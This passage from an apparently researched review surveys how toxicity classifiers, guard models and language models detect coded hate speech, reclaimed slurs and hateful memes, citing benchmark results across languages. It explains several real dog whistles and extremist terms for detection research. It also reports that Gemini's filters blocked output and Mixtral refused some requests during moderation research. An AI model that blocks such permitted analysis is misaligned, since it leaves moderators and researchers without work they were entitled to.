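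*HateDay* (2024) tested hate-speech detectors on 240,000 tweets sampled at random from everything posted on September 21, 2022, and found that tests on standard academic datasets substantially overestimate how well detectors work. Performance was lowest in non-European languages. The gap exists partly because hate speech is rare, but also because the detectors had trouble telling hate from merely offensive speech, and because the groups that academic datasets cover differ from the groups that people attack in practice.

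### Harm that classifiers miss

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether dog whistles lower toxicity scores. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test set for hate-speech detectors, and filled the blank in each with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dog whistle. They then ran the resulting 7,665 sentences, which covered racism, antisemitism and transphobia, through Perspective. For all three kinds of prejudice, sentences with dog whistles received lower average scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack than the same sentences with ordinary group names or slurs.

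A low score was not always a clear mistake, because a hostile sentence about "bankers," read literally, attacks a profession. The experiment can't show whether Perspective had not learned the coded meaning or had scored the sentence on the more common one. It may also understate the problem, because the templates were already hateful and a person who wants deniability would probably write a milder sentence.

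Perspective gave slurs, especially antisemitic ones, lower toxicity scores on average than ordinary group names. The pattern varied a lot from word to word, though, and sentences with the n-word almost always scored higher than the same sentences with "Black". Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective did not recognise some slurs as names for groups. If so, gaps in its vocabulary made it miss open abuse as well as coded abuse.

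These scores date from 2023 or earlier, and Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without publishing version numbers. In their paper on the service's closure, Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw is closing Perspective API, citing lower demand for a standalone tool, and is offering customers no direct help with moving to another one. It stopped accepting new usage requests after February 2026. Once the service closes at the end of December, nobody will be able to repeat the dog-whistle test on it, although Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

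Other moderation services had the same weakness as Perspective. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial services in 2024 with more than five million queries (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). On ToxiGen, a partly machine-generated collection of implicit hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences, Microsoft's service 63.9% and Amazon's 51.9%. On Civil Comments, a set of longer and more explicit comments, they missed 20.9%, 28.1% and 8.1%, respectively.

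Some of those misses came from the choice of threshold. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 82.9%, so it usually scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one, even though most hateful sentences fell below the cut-off. It flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences, so there was room to lower the threshold. However, ToxiGen tests implicit hate in general. If a coded word also had a common innocent use, the text would provide much less evidence for ranking hateful messages above harmless ones.

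Google's service missed fewer of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen (35.5%), but it flagged 39.1% of the harmless ones. Of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385. The auditors found that the services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. A classifier that does this catches some implicit hate only because the group is named, and it misses the coded version, which leaves the name out.

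### Harmless speech that classifiers flag

The same habit penalises people for the way their communities talk. In early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues studied tweets in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. According to a review by Sabadin and colleagues, classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label those tweets offensive as other tweets. The same was true of tweets by people who identified themselves as African American. Part of the bias came from the annotators, who labelled fewer tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. Also in 2019, Thomas Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in every one.

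Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) compared the tweets of prominent American drag queens with those of white nationalists. A toxicity-scoring service rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than the white nationalists' accounts. Drag queens often trade mock insults, which the researchers describe as a friendly practice that helps people cope with hostility, but the insults look real out of context. White nationalists who avoid rude words can look polite. A platform that ranked accounts by this score would therefore have sent its moderators to some drag queens before white nationalists.

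HateCheck, built in 2021 by Paul Röttger and colleagues, tests whether classifiers can tell reclaimed uses of a term from hateful ones. It pairs sentences such as "We fought hard for queer rights" with hateful sentences that contain the same word. Röttger and colleagues tested two research models and two commercial services. The four systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed uses, and the commercial services did worst. All four handled harmless profanity almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, in which harmless profanity is common and friendly uses of slurs are rare.

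Newer systems have not solved this. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models, four moderation systems and Perspective on the 300 posts from *IYKYK*. They measured each system's agreement with the annotators' majority labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero, and the highest score was 0.04.

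About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. As a group, the systems built for moderation did no better than the general-purpose models.

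Some of this may not be the models' fault. The annotators labelled reclamation after a question that told them to suppose the author was in the group, while the models' basic prompt only defined the task, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information. AllenAI built WildGuard mainly to check conversations with chatbots, and Chance and Chang had to treat its "harmful request" verdict as "derogatory". The general-purpose models, which included GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

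### Five open systems in eleven languages

Most of the studies above measured either missed harm or wrongful flags, usually in English. Sabadin and colleagues measured both in eleven languages in October 2026. Two of the three authors are co-founders or executives of Tuteliq AB, which develops software for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and the third is a senior adviser to it. They argue that moderation should judge a message by what it does, not by its vocabulary, and Tuteliq would benefit if the field agreed. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and the test sentences and models are public.

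The sentences came from HateCheck and its multilingual successor, and native-speaking experts wrote or checked them. For each language, the researchers compared 138 to 145 examples of implicit hate with 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate on the surface. The harmless sentences included neutral mentions of a group, replies that quote hate to condemn it, negated hate, friendly profanity and, in English only, reclaimed slurs.

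The researchers tested five openly available systems on the sentences: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of the guard model Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. The guard models were slower, so the researchers gave them all the implicit hate sentences but only a sample of at least 418 harmless sentences in most languages.

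For each system except the keyword list, the researchers calculated the AUC for ranking implicit hate above harmless sentences. They compared this with the balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on hateful and harmless sentences) of individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases. The keyword list gives no score to rank by, so they calculated its balanced accuracy instead. Comparing AUC with balanced accuracy favours the software, because AUC does not depend on choosing a good threshold.

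Even so, 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language fell reliably short of the native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest of the eleven languages:

| | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC or balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0–52.7% | 54.3–100% | 0.43–0.53 |
| Toxicity classifier | 39.1–61.8% | 18.6–54.3% | 0.52–0.64 |
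| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 22.7–49.9% | 15.0–72.1% | 0.54–0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.9–31.1% | 8.6–77.1% | 0.54–0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 56.7–69.0% | 0.7–40.0% | 0.54–0.87 |
| Native speakers | – | – | 0.70–0.99 |

Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the standard was low because annotators had themselves labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. The standard was highest in English, because its test set kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed, but even without English, 46 of 50 combinations fell short.

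The two kinds of error affected different languages for different reasons. The keyword list flagged 52.7% of the harmless English sentences. Few of its words matched in Arabic, so it flagged 4.3% of the harmless sentences there and missed all the implicit hate. The toxicity classifier gave a typical harmless sentence a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so the same threshold was lax in French and strict in Portuguese.

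Larger guard models helped most in languages where guard models already worked. In nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of harmless sentences in Arabic, more than in any other language. It also missed 15.9% of the implicit hate in Arabic, compared with at most 5.7% in every other language except Hindi. Arabic speakers could therefore suffer more from both kinds of error.

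The Hindi sentences used the Latin alphabet, as much informal Hindi online does, but the keyword list had its Hindi entries in Devanagari script. The list therefore flagged none of the sentences, which meant it made no wrongful flags but also caught no hate. All three guard models also flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi and missed the most hate there. An auditor who checked only for wrongful flags would have concluded that these systems treated Hindi speakers best.

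Some of the language gaps are probably noise. Even if a system treated all eleven languages equally, chance would produce some gap between the best and worst, and each language had only about 20 templates for implicit hate. Sabadin and colleagues therefore estimated the gap that chance alone would produce. For the large Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate was 68.6 points against an expected 23.5, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Its gap in wrongful flags was 11.2 points against an expected 11.6, which is consistent with equal treatment.

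The study's largest weakness is that it tested the guard models on a task they weren't designed for. Their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech. A guard that treats any quotation of hate as unsafe would flag many replies that condemn it, and the study would count those flags as failures to understand the replies. The systems did worse than native speakers, but this is therefore weaker evidence that they "decide on form" than the paper suggests. The sentences are also artificial, the hateful and harmless ones aren't matched pairs, and some may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the results. The paper does not test its larger claim that detectors of harmful behaviour would work more evenly across languages.

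The native speakers also had only the text, and in ten of the eleven languages their balanced accuracy was at least 0.85. The accuracy limit therefore can't explain most of the errors in this test, and better models could remove many of them without any information about the author or audience. However, a native speaker who received only the message about keeping chats secret from a parent would do no better than the software. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public test set with pairs of that kind for grooming, coercion or scams, so nobody has measured what share of real moderation errors such pairs account for.

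### Different systems, different verdicts

If the words alone don't settle whether a message is harmful, the verdict depends on which system classifies it. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, using more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. They built the sentences from interchangeable parts so that each group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences. The systems were OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective.

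On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Scores for hateful sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.417 (OpenAI's moderation service) to 0.943 (Mistral's), and scores for those about Christians ranged from 0.588 to 0.970. The standard deviation of the seven systems' scores exceeded 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The systems agreed more about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class or special interests.

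These averages somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because the scales aren't equivalent. Mistral's moderation service appeared to flag sentences above 0.629 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so a sentence scored 0.5 would be allowed by Mistral's and flagged by OpenAI's. The difference in scales explains less of the disagreement over sentences that paired a slur with praise, on the pattern "All [slur] are great people". With racial slurs, especially anti-Black ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences between 0.855 and 0.998 and OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142, a gap that no plausible adjustment of the scales would close.

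Both answers are defensible, because an outsider who writes such a sentence may be mocking the group, while a member may mean it warmly. A high score suits a site where most authors are hostile outsiders, and a low score suits a community forum. The two systems' scores in effect correspond to different values of $p$ in the accuracy limit.

Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that their templates can't reproduce coded language or subtle cultural references, and all seven systems date from 2025 or earlier, so their figures can't show how much today's systems would disagree about a dog whistle. Even so, a post that one site allows may be removed from another that uses a different system. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching notes that Facebook, Instagram and X don't disclose which models they use, though he thinks it "highly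 likely" that they use these or similar ones, or are seriously considering it. A user whose post is removed usually can't find out which system flagged it or what that system assumed about the author.

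## How well language models recognise known codes and discover new ones

A large language model has an advantage over a keyword list when it meets a code, because it may have read about the code already. Its training text can include news reports, glossaries and arguments about what particular words mean. How far this knowledge helps depends on the task, and researchers have tested four:

- **Defining.** The model gets a word that someone has listed as a code and explains the hidden meaning.
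- **Disambiguating.** The model gets the word, its hidden meaning and some sentences, and picks out the coded uses.
- **Noticing.** The model gets a post and has to spot any code in it.
- **Discovering.** The system gets a large collection of posts and has to find codes that are missing from its list.

Discovery is by far the hardest. Most of what the best systems suggest is wrong.

### Defining a listed code

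Early tests used GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked it for the covert meanings of the dog whistles in their glossary, and it did better when the prompt also explained what a dog whistle is. They also asked it for its own examples and compared these with the glossary. According to de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) in *IYKYK*, Mendelsohn's team tried only five samples of real usage and called for a larger study.

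*IYKYK* (unrelated to the similarly titled study of reclaimed slurs) is a much larger test. De Kock and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynistic one. They then had Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter open model, define 300 terms from each forum under four conditions. The prompt contained either a general definition of in-group language, full instructions that named the forum and its ideology, or those instructions plus one or ten posts containing the term. Human experts marked the answers.

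Llama defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly when given only the general definition, and 90.3% when given ten posts. On Stormfront terms it reached 73.5% with ten posts, little better than with one. The model evidently worked out many meanings from context, but context helps less with Stormfront's vocabulary, which relies more on acronyms and symbols. For example, Llama expanded the Ku Klux Klan acronym KLASP as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount" instead of "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", which nobody could guess from the surrounding sentence.

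Extra posts can also mislead. "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts the researchers supplied for it were about actual helicopters.

Some of Llama's wrong definitions could cause a moderator who relied on them to miss a suicide risk or a threat. It defined "roping", which means suicide on Incels, as forming romantic relationships, and a phrase for committing mass murder as extreme distress or rage.

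### Telling coded uses from ordinary ones

A moderator who already knows a code's meaning needs help finding the posts that use it. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, tested this with words such as "soy", which usually refers to soybeans but can also mock liberal men as weak and effeminate. Their method has four steps:

1. The prompt defines "dog whistle", names one word and gives its coded meaning.
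2. It lists about ten sentences that contain the word.
3. The model labels each sentence as coded or not, with an explanation.
4. The researchers run the same prompt one, three or five times and keep only the labels that stay the same.

On 124 sentences covering 13 dog whistles, GPT-4's precision reached 96.2%. Discarding inconsistent answers reduced recall, so the method missed more coded uses. Gemini's answers varied more between runs than GPT-4's, and Google's software blocked some of its output even after the researchers lowered the adjustable safety settings. Mixtral, an open model, refused some requests. Safety measures that stop a model from discussing hateful language can therefore stop it from helping moderators.

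Kruk and colleagues then used the method to build the Silent Signals dataset, which covers 298 dog whistles. They searched Reddit comments and US congressional records for terms from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary and found about 7.1 million passages. They had GPT-4 classify about 100,000 of these three times each and kept the 16,550 that it consistently labelled as coded.

The researchers checked 400 of these examples by hand and found a precision of 85.3%, compared with 95.7% in the small test. At that rate, about 2,400 of the 16,550 examples are wrong. The check covered only passages that GPT-4 had accepted, so it gives no estimate of how many coded uses GPT-4 rejected.

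Some of the errors reflected gaps in the glossary. It lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, for example, but some Reddit users had applied the word to liberals who support LGBTQ+ rights. Counting such cases as correct raises GPT-4's precision to 89.4%. In most of the remaining errors, the speaker or writer referred to the coded meaning without intending to attack the group. In 2001, for instance, the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned of fears in the Muslim world that the American campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. A platform that enforced GPT-4's labels automatically would sometimes punish people for criticising the prejudice behind a code.

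### Noticing a code in a post

Kruk and colleagues also tested models without telling them which word to check. Of the 100 sentences, 50 contained a dog whistle, 25 used a listed word innocently, and 25 contained no listed word. The model had to say whether a dog whistle was present and, if so, identify and define it. For comparison, 62 crowdworkers answered the same questions, choosing terms and definitions from seven options.

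The table gives F1 scores out of 100, with and without worked examples in the prompt:

| | Crowdworkers | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, examples | Gemini, no examples | Gemini, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is one present? | 64.8 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 80.0 | 88.3 |
| Which words? | 33.6 | 48.0 | 68.2 | 61.5 | 76.0 |
| What does it mean? | 29.7 | 37.1 | 61.9 | 56.0 | 73.5 |

GPT-4 did well at answering yes or no, but without worked examples it often couldn't give the right reason. The models sometimes answered "yes" correctly but then picked out a provocative phrase that wasn't coded. A test that records only the yes or no would count those answers as correct.

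The models nearly always beat the crowdworkers, even though the crowdworkers had multiple-choice options. Mixtral without examples did slightly worse than the crowdworkers on the yes-or-no question. Crowdworkers are mostly outsiders to these codes, so the comparison suggests that the models knew more codes than the general public, but it can't show whether they knew as many as a specialist or a member of a targeted group.

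GPT-4's yes-or-no score also looks less impressive when converted into errors. An accuracy of 85% and an F1 of 85.7 on 100 evenly split sentences imply that it caught 45 of the 50 dog whistles and wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 harmless sentences. At those rates, if one post in 50 on a platform contained a dog whistle, only about 8% of flags would be right. Ordinary posts are probably easier to classify than the test's harmless sentences, though, because half of those contained a listed word.

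The test prompt also explained what a dog whistle is and asked the model to look for one. A model that screens posts for every kind of harm at once gets no such hint, and might do worse.

De Kock and colleagues ran a related test on vocabulary from two forums, Incels and Stormfront. They used word-usage statistics to select 3,050 candidate words for each forum. An expert then judged whether seeing each word in a neutral setting would make it more likely that the writer belonged to the community, which produced 1,401 in-group words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. Llama 3.3 was the best of the seven models at judging single words, with an F1 of 80.0 on Incels and 64.4 on Stormfront. Results were broadly similar when the models had to pick the words out of posts.

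Llama scored higher on Incels than on Stormfront, but in-group words were much more common in the Incels set. A program that labelled every word in-group would have scored about 63 on Incels and 23 on Stormfront, so Llama beat this baseline by more on Stormfront. Many of the Incels words also share a few fragments, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without the words containing the most common fragments, the best Incels score falls to 71.0.

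In-group words aren't necessarily harmful, because forum members also use their slang to discuss harmless subjects. Even a perfect score here would show only that a model can recognise how members talk, and using their slang is a poor reason for a post to be removed.

Developers commonly remove toxic text from training data so that models won't produce it, which may have made these tasks harder. De Kock and colleagues added some back by giving a smaller model further training on the Incel forum posts, then trained it to rate how radical a text was. The forum posts raised its average F1 across the rating levels by up to 5.2 points, to 62.1. The gain is modest, but it appeared even though the test texts came mostly from jihadist and alt-right sources. A platform might therefore do better with one model for monitoring extremism and another for talking to the public.

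### Recognising antisemitism in reports

Moderators and civil society groups also work from reports that describe what someone said or did. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and a small Llama 3.2 model on 8,932 reports of antisemitic incidents from two American organisations, the AMCHA Initiative and the Anti-Defamation League.

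GPT-4o recognised 93.6% of the AMCHA incidents and 97.6% of the Anti-Defamation League's as antisemitic. It flagged none of a set of artificial reports about harmless Jewish events, such as a Passover seder. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o wrote the harmless reports itself and a seder is not a borderline case. The small Llama model flagged 1.6% of the harmless reports, and 13.4% when the prompt added definitions of antisemitism and its categories.

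Sorting the AMCHA incidents by type was harder, and the results are more relevant to codes. Without definitions, GPT-4o had an F1 of 86.8 for physical assault but only 61.8 for "historical" antisemitism, the category for traditional symbols and tropes such as the myth of a Jewish world conspiracy. Definitions raised the score for historical antisemitism to 74.7 and barely changed the score for assault. Recognising a trope takes some knowledge of its history, which the definitions partly supplied, whereas most people can recognise an assault from a description. However, definitions also lowered GPT-4o's detection rate on the Anti-Defamation League reports from 97.6% to 90.8%.

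All the real reports also came from organisations that had already recognised the antisemitism. A model reading the original post would often have less information. Halevy and colleagues describe performance on antisemitic language itself, in tests published in 2024 and 2025, as "still far from perfect".

### Discovering unlisted codes

Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, created a test of discovery. They started with the dog whistles from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary that appeared in a collection of posts. A system received 20% of them as "seeds" and had to find the other 80% in the posts. The researchers used three collections:

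- about 16,000 posts from Silent Signals, all of which contain a dog whistle according to GPT-4
- about 300,000 posts from Gab, an alt-right alternative to Twitter
- 7 million tweets, of which 1 million contained a listed term

They scored each system with a measure that gives precision ($P$) more weight than recall ($R$), because a person has to check every wrong suggestion:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

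Older methods such as Word2Vec did very badly. Word2Vec turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it, then looks for words whose numbers are similar to those of the seed words. Its best score was 5.9 out of 100.

Sasse and colleagues' own system, EarShot, compares whole posts:

1. A small model turns every post into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
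2. For each post that contains a seed, EarShot retrieves the most similar other post.
3. In the "direct" version, a language model reads the retrieved posts and lists any dog whistles. In the "filter" version, a hate-speech classifier or a language model discards posts that seem harmless, and a keyword extractor picks out the most important words from the rest.

The best result for each method, in percentages, was:

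| Collection | Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Signals | Word2Vec | 5.5 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| | EarShot, direct | 20.3 | 56.3 | 23.3 |
| | EarShot, filter | 14.9 | 13.5 | 14.6 |
| Gab | Word2Vec | 1.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| | EarShot, direct | 3.0 | 13.6 | 3.5 |
| | EarShot, filter | 14.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Twitter | Word2Vec | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| | EarShot, direct | 0.9 | 60.3 | 1.2 |
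| | EarShot, filter | 10.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

The Twitter rows describe a collection containing about 140 hidden codes. The filter version found roughly two of them in a list of about 20 suggestions. The direct version found roughly 85, but its list must have contained about 9,000 suggestions. At half a minute each, a reviewer would need 75 hours to check them. The task was still easier than searching all of Twitter, because the researchers had made sure that one tweet in seven contained a listed term.

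The scoring was harsh in that it counted any genuine code missing from the glossary as an error. Sasse and colleagues also used small open models, and larger ones might produce better lists.

EarShot found none of the emoji codes and missed phrases with common literal uses, such as "Federal Reserve". It also had trouble with recent terms such as "jogger", which became a racist code in 2020 after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running. On Gab, the best-scoring version mostly returned open slurs, probably because its hate-speech filter kept only the most blatant posts. Word2Vec scored lower there but found subtler codes, so the tool with the highest F0.5 score may not be the one a moderator would want.

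Low precision matters less when experts review the output. Wu, Kikkisetti and colleagues take this approach in the first issue of Digital Hate Review, a journal that launched in September 2026. They observe that systems trained on known slurs tend to miss new vocabulary, so they offer a tool that finds new terms for researchers and practitioners, who then judge what the terms mean and whether they are hateful. The tool does not classify posts. If it suggests a harmless word, an expert loses a little time, whereas the same mistake by a classifier could lead to a user losing their post or account.

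*Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech emergence* (Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier pipeline that two members of the team had worked on. It compared candidate expressions from extremist social media with known antisemitic ones. Here too, people vetted the terms before anyone used them.

Wu and colleagues support their case with a study of 304 comments on the websites of *Die Zeit* and *The Guardian* that equated Israel's actions with Nazism. Only one was explicit, and the other 303 used devices such as irony, analogies and coded language. The study covers one kind of comparison on two newspaper sites, so it can't be used to estimate how much hate speech in general is implicit.

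Expert judgment takes a lot of labour. In Hendrix (2026), *Matthias J. Becker on the Launch of Digital Hate Review*, the journal's editor describes an earlier project on antisemitism in mainstream online discussion, in which a team of around 25 scholars produced a corpus of more than 300,000 annotated comments in English, French and German. A discovery tool could direct such a team to the places where new terms first appear. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Lexical laundering* (2026) traces antisemitic slang from the forum 4chan into mainstream feeds, where it keeps its in-group meaning, so monitoring fringe forums might give moderators some warning.

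People also have to decide which discovered terms to leave alone. Sasse and colleagues warn that a tool for finding coded language could expose terms that protect activists or marginalised groups, and might disproportionately label minority communities' language as dog whistles. They recommend that people review the output.

### Tests built from exposed codes

Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary supplied the codes for FETCH!, Silent Signals and their own GPT-3 tests. It contains only codes that someone had exposed by 2023, and the most successful codes may be ones no researcher has noticed. FETCH! leaves most of the glossary out of the system's seed list, but it can't remove the glossary from a language model's training data. Sasse and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. EarShot's bias toward older codes fits that explanation, though older codes may also be more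 common in the posts.

FETCH! also depends on Silent Signals, whose examples it uses as its easiest collection. GPT-4 chose those examples, so a system with the same blind spots as GPT-4 would lose no points for them on these examples.

A stricter test would use codes that appeared after a model's training ended, labelled by people who know them and mixed with a realistic number of harmless posts. De Kock and colleagues came closer to this by having experts label new candidate words from posts up to 2024. But those posts were public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

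The language models in these tests all date from 2024 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. The newer models would probably define and disambiguate listed codes better, and could well produce shorter, more accurate lists of new ones. Some of their improvement on these tests might come from training on the glossary and the papers about it. Greater capability would help least with codes that are new, arbitrary and undiscussed, because the model would have no prior knowledge of them and no useful context.

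Researchers have also given coded hate less attention than its difficulty warrants. Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate-speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. Vergani (2026) reports in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* that 55.4% of these studies used language models or related transformer models, but only 17 (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate. Only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, although studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to report one as earlier studies.

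## Memes: meaning from image, caption and shared reference

Viewers of a meme combine what the picture shows, what the caption says, and what the template or character has come to stand for. A language model that has read about a code can often recognise it in a sentence, but a meme's caption may contain no code. A classifier that receives the picture and the caption still has to know or look up what the template or character stands for.

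### One frog, several meanings

Pepe the Frog first appeared in 2005 as a character in Matt Furie's webcomic *Boy's Club*. From 2008 it spread as a meme on sites such as Myspace and the forum 4chan, often with the character's line "Feels good man". White supremacists later made their own versions, and the Anti-Defamation League lists the frog as a hate symbol. It nevertheless became an icon of the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and 2020.

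Suppose someone posts a smiling Pepe captioned "Feels good man" under a news report about an attack on a synagogue. Neither the picture nor the caption is hostile in itself. A viewer who knows only the comic might find the post tasteless, while a viewer who knows the far-right versions would probably take it as approval of the attack. The same meme would be cheerful under a graduation photo.

A meme's template can also signal something about its author, even if the caption is bland. *Social Meme-ing* (2023) grouped memes from Reddit by what their templates mean, so one group could contain different pictures. It found that the choice of template was socially meaningful, much as the choice between two words can be.

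### Facebook's Hateful Memes Challenge

In May 2020 Facebook AI launched a $100,000 competition to detect hateful memes. Researchers already knew that models could do well on some picture-and-text tests while almost ignoring the picture. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, describe how they tried to prevent this. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a minimal change to the picture or the caption that would make it harmless. The team called these swaps "benign confounders" and illustrated them with a meme that is mean but not hateful:

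| Picture | Caption | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | "love the way you smell today" | Mean |
| Roses | "love the way you smell today" | Harmless |
| Skunk | "skunks have a very particular smell" | Harmless |

A classifier that receives only the caption has to give the first two rows the same score, and one that receives only the picture can't distinguish the first row from the third.

Half of the test set was hateful. Memes that were hateful only when picture and caption were combined made up 40% of the set, and memes with a picture or caption that was hateful on its own made up 10%. The harmless half consisted of memes with a swapped picture (20%), memes with a swapped caption (20%) and unrelated memes (10%). If each meme with a swapped picture shares its caption with a different hateful meme in the test set, a text-only classifier must get one meme in each pair wrong, which caps its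 accuracy at 80%. Coded words limit accuracy in the same way, except that with memes the missing information is in the picture.

BERT, the text-only model, scored 62.8%. The best image-only model scored 52.7%, barely better than guessing, and the best model that used both text and image scored 69.5%. Trained human annotators scored 84.7%.

More than 3,300 people entered the competition. According to Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020), the top entry had an AUC of 0.845 on a new set of memes. This isn't comparable with the annotators' figure, which is an accuracy. The best of the original models had an AUC of 0.754 and an accuracy of 69.5%. The leading teams mostly combined several vision-and-language models, and some added rules or outside knowledge. Facebook AI described the underlying problem as "far from solved".

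The dataset also leaves out much of the third layer. To avoid licensing problems, annotators replaced each meme's image with a stock photo from Getty Images and discarded the meme if no photo preserved its meaning. No stock photo of a frog can replace Pepe, so annotators would have discarded most memes that depend on a particular character. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify what meme characters stand for.

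### Results in 2025 and 2026

Many current detectors are multimodal models, which convert a picture into units that a language model can process together with the caption. *Beyond Hate* (2026) uses a simple setup in which the model receives a meme, its text and a prompt to classify the content as "Hateful" or "Neutral". The study used GPT-5.1 and two open models with 7 billion parameters, a size that is more affordable for moderation teams to run.

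Asking a general-purpose model in this way is convenient, but specialised training has produced better scores. In *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on the Hateful Memes dataset, where it reached 71.3% accuracy with a prompt tuned to the dataset and 66.4% without one. The open model Qwen2-VL-7B reached 78.6% after ordinary training on labelled memes and 82.1% with the researchers' own method. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so today's general-purpose models would probably do better.

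The same method brought the AUC to 0.911. Two years earlier, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported 0.870 for the team's previous system in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*. The accuracy of 82.1% is close to the annotators' 84.7%, although the two figures may come from different subsets of the memes. Half of the test memes are hateful, so precision would be much lower on a real platform, where hateful memes are rarer.

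Newer systems don't always score higher. Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *GatedCLIP*, report an AUC of 0.66 for a system with only 350,000 trainable parameters, which is worse than the best of the original models in 2020. They built it on CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents pictures and texts as embeddings that software can compare. Their CLIP baseline had an AUC of 0.49, about the same as guessing, whereas Mei and colleagues got 0.798 by fine-tuning CLIP on the dataset. Evidently, the underlying model is a poor guide to how well a detector will work.

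*Learn Before You Judge* (2026) reports the best results so far on three public benchmarks. Its method collects background knowledge about memes, trains a model on that knowledge, and then trains the model to detect hate. A final stage adjusts the model's boundary between hateful and non-hateful memes. This order is meant to stop learning to explain memes from interfering with learning to classify them.

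### Looking up similar memes

Knowledge that a model acquires in training goes out of date as people invent new memes. With retrieval, which researchers also use for text, the system looks up labelled memes that resemble the new one. The 2025 method works as follows:

1. The researchers train a multimodal model to answer "benign" or "hateful", together with a small network that turns each meme into an embedding.
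2. They freeze the large model and continue training the small network. Similar memes with the same label move closer together, and lookalikes with opposite labels move apart.
3. For a new meme, the system finds the $K$ labelled memes in a database with the most similar embeddings. Accuracy stops improving much once $K$ reaches about 20.
4. The labels of these memes count as votes, weighted by similarity.

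If $s_k$ is the similarity of the $k$-th retrieved meme, and $y_k$ is 1 when that meme is hateful and −1 when it is benign, the score is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k s_k\right)$$

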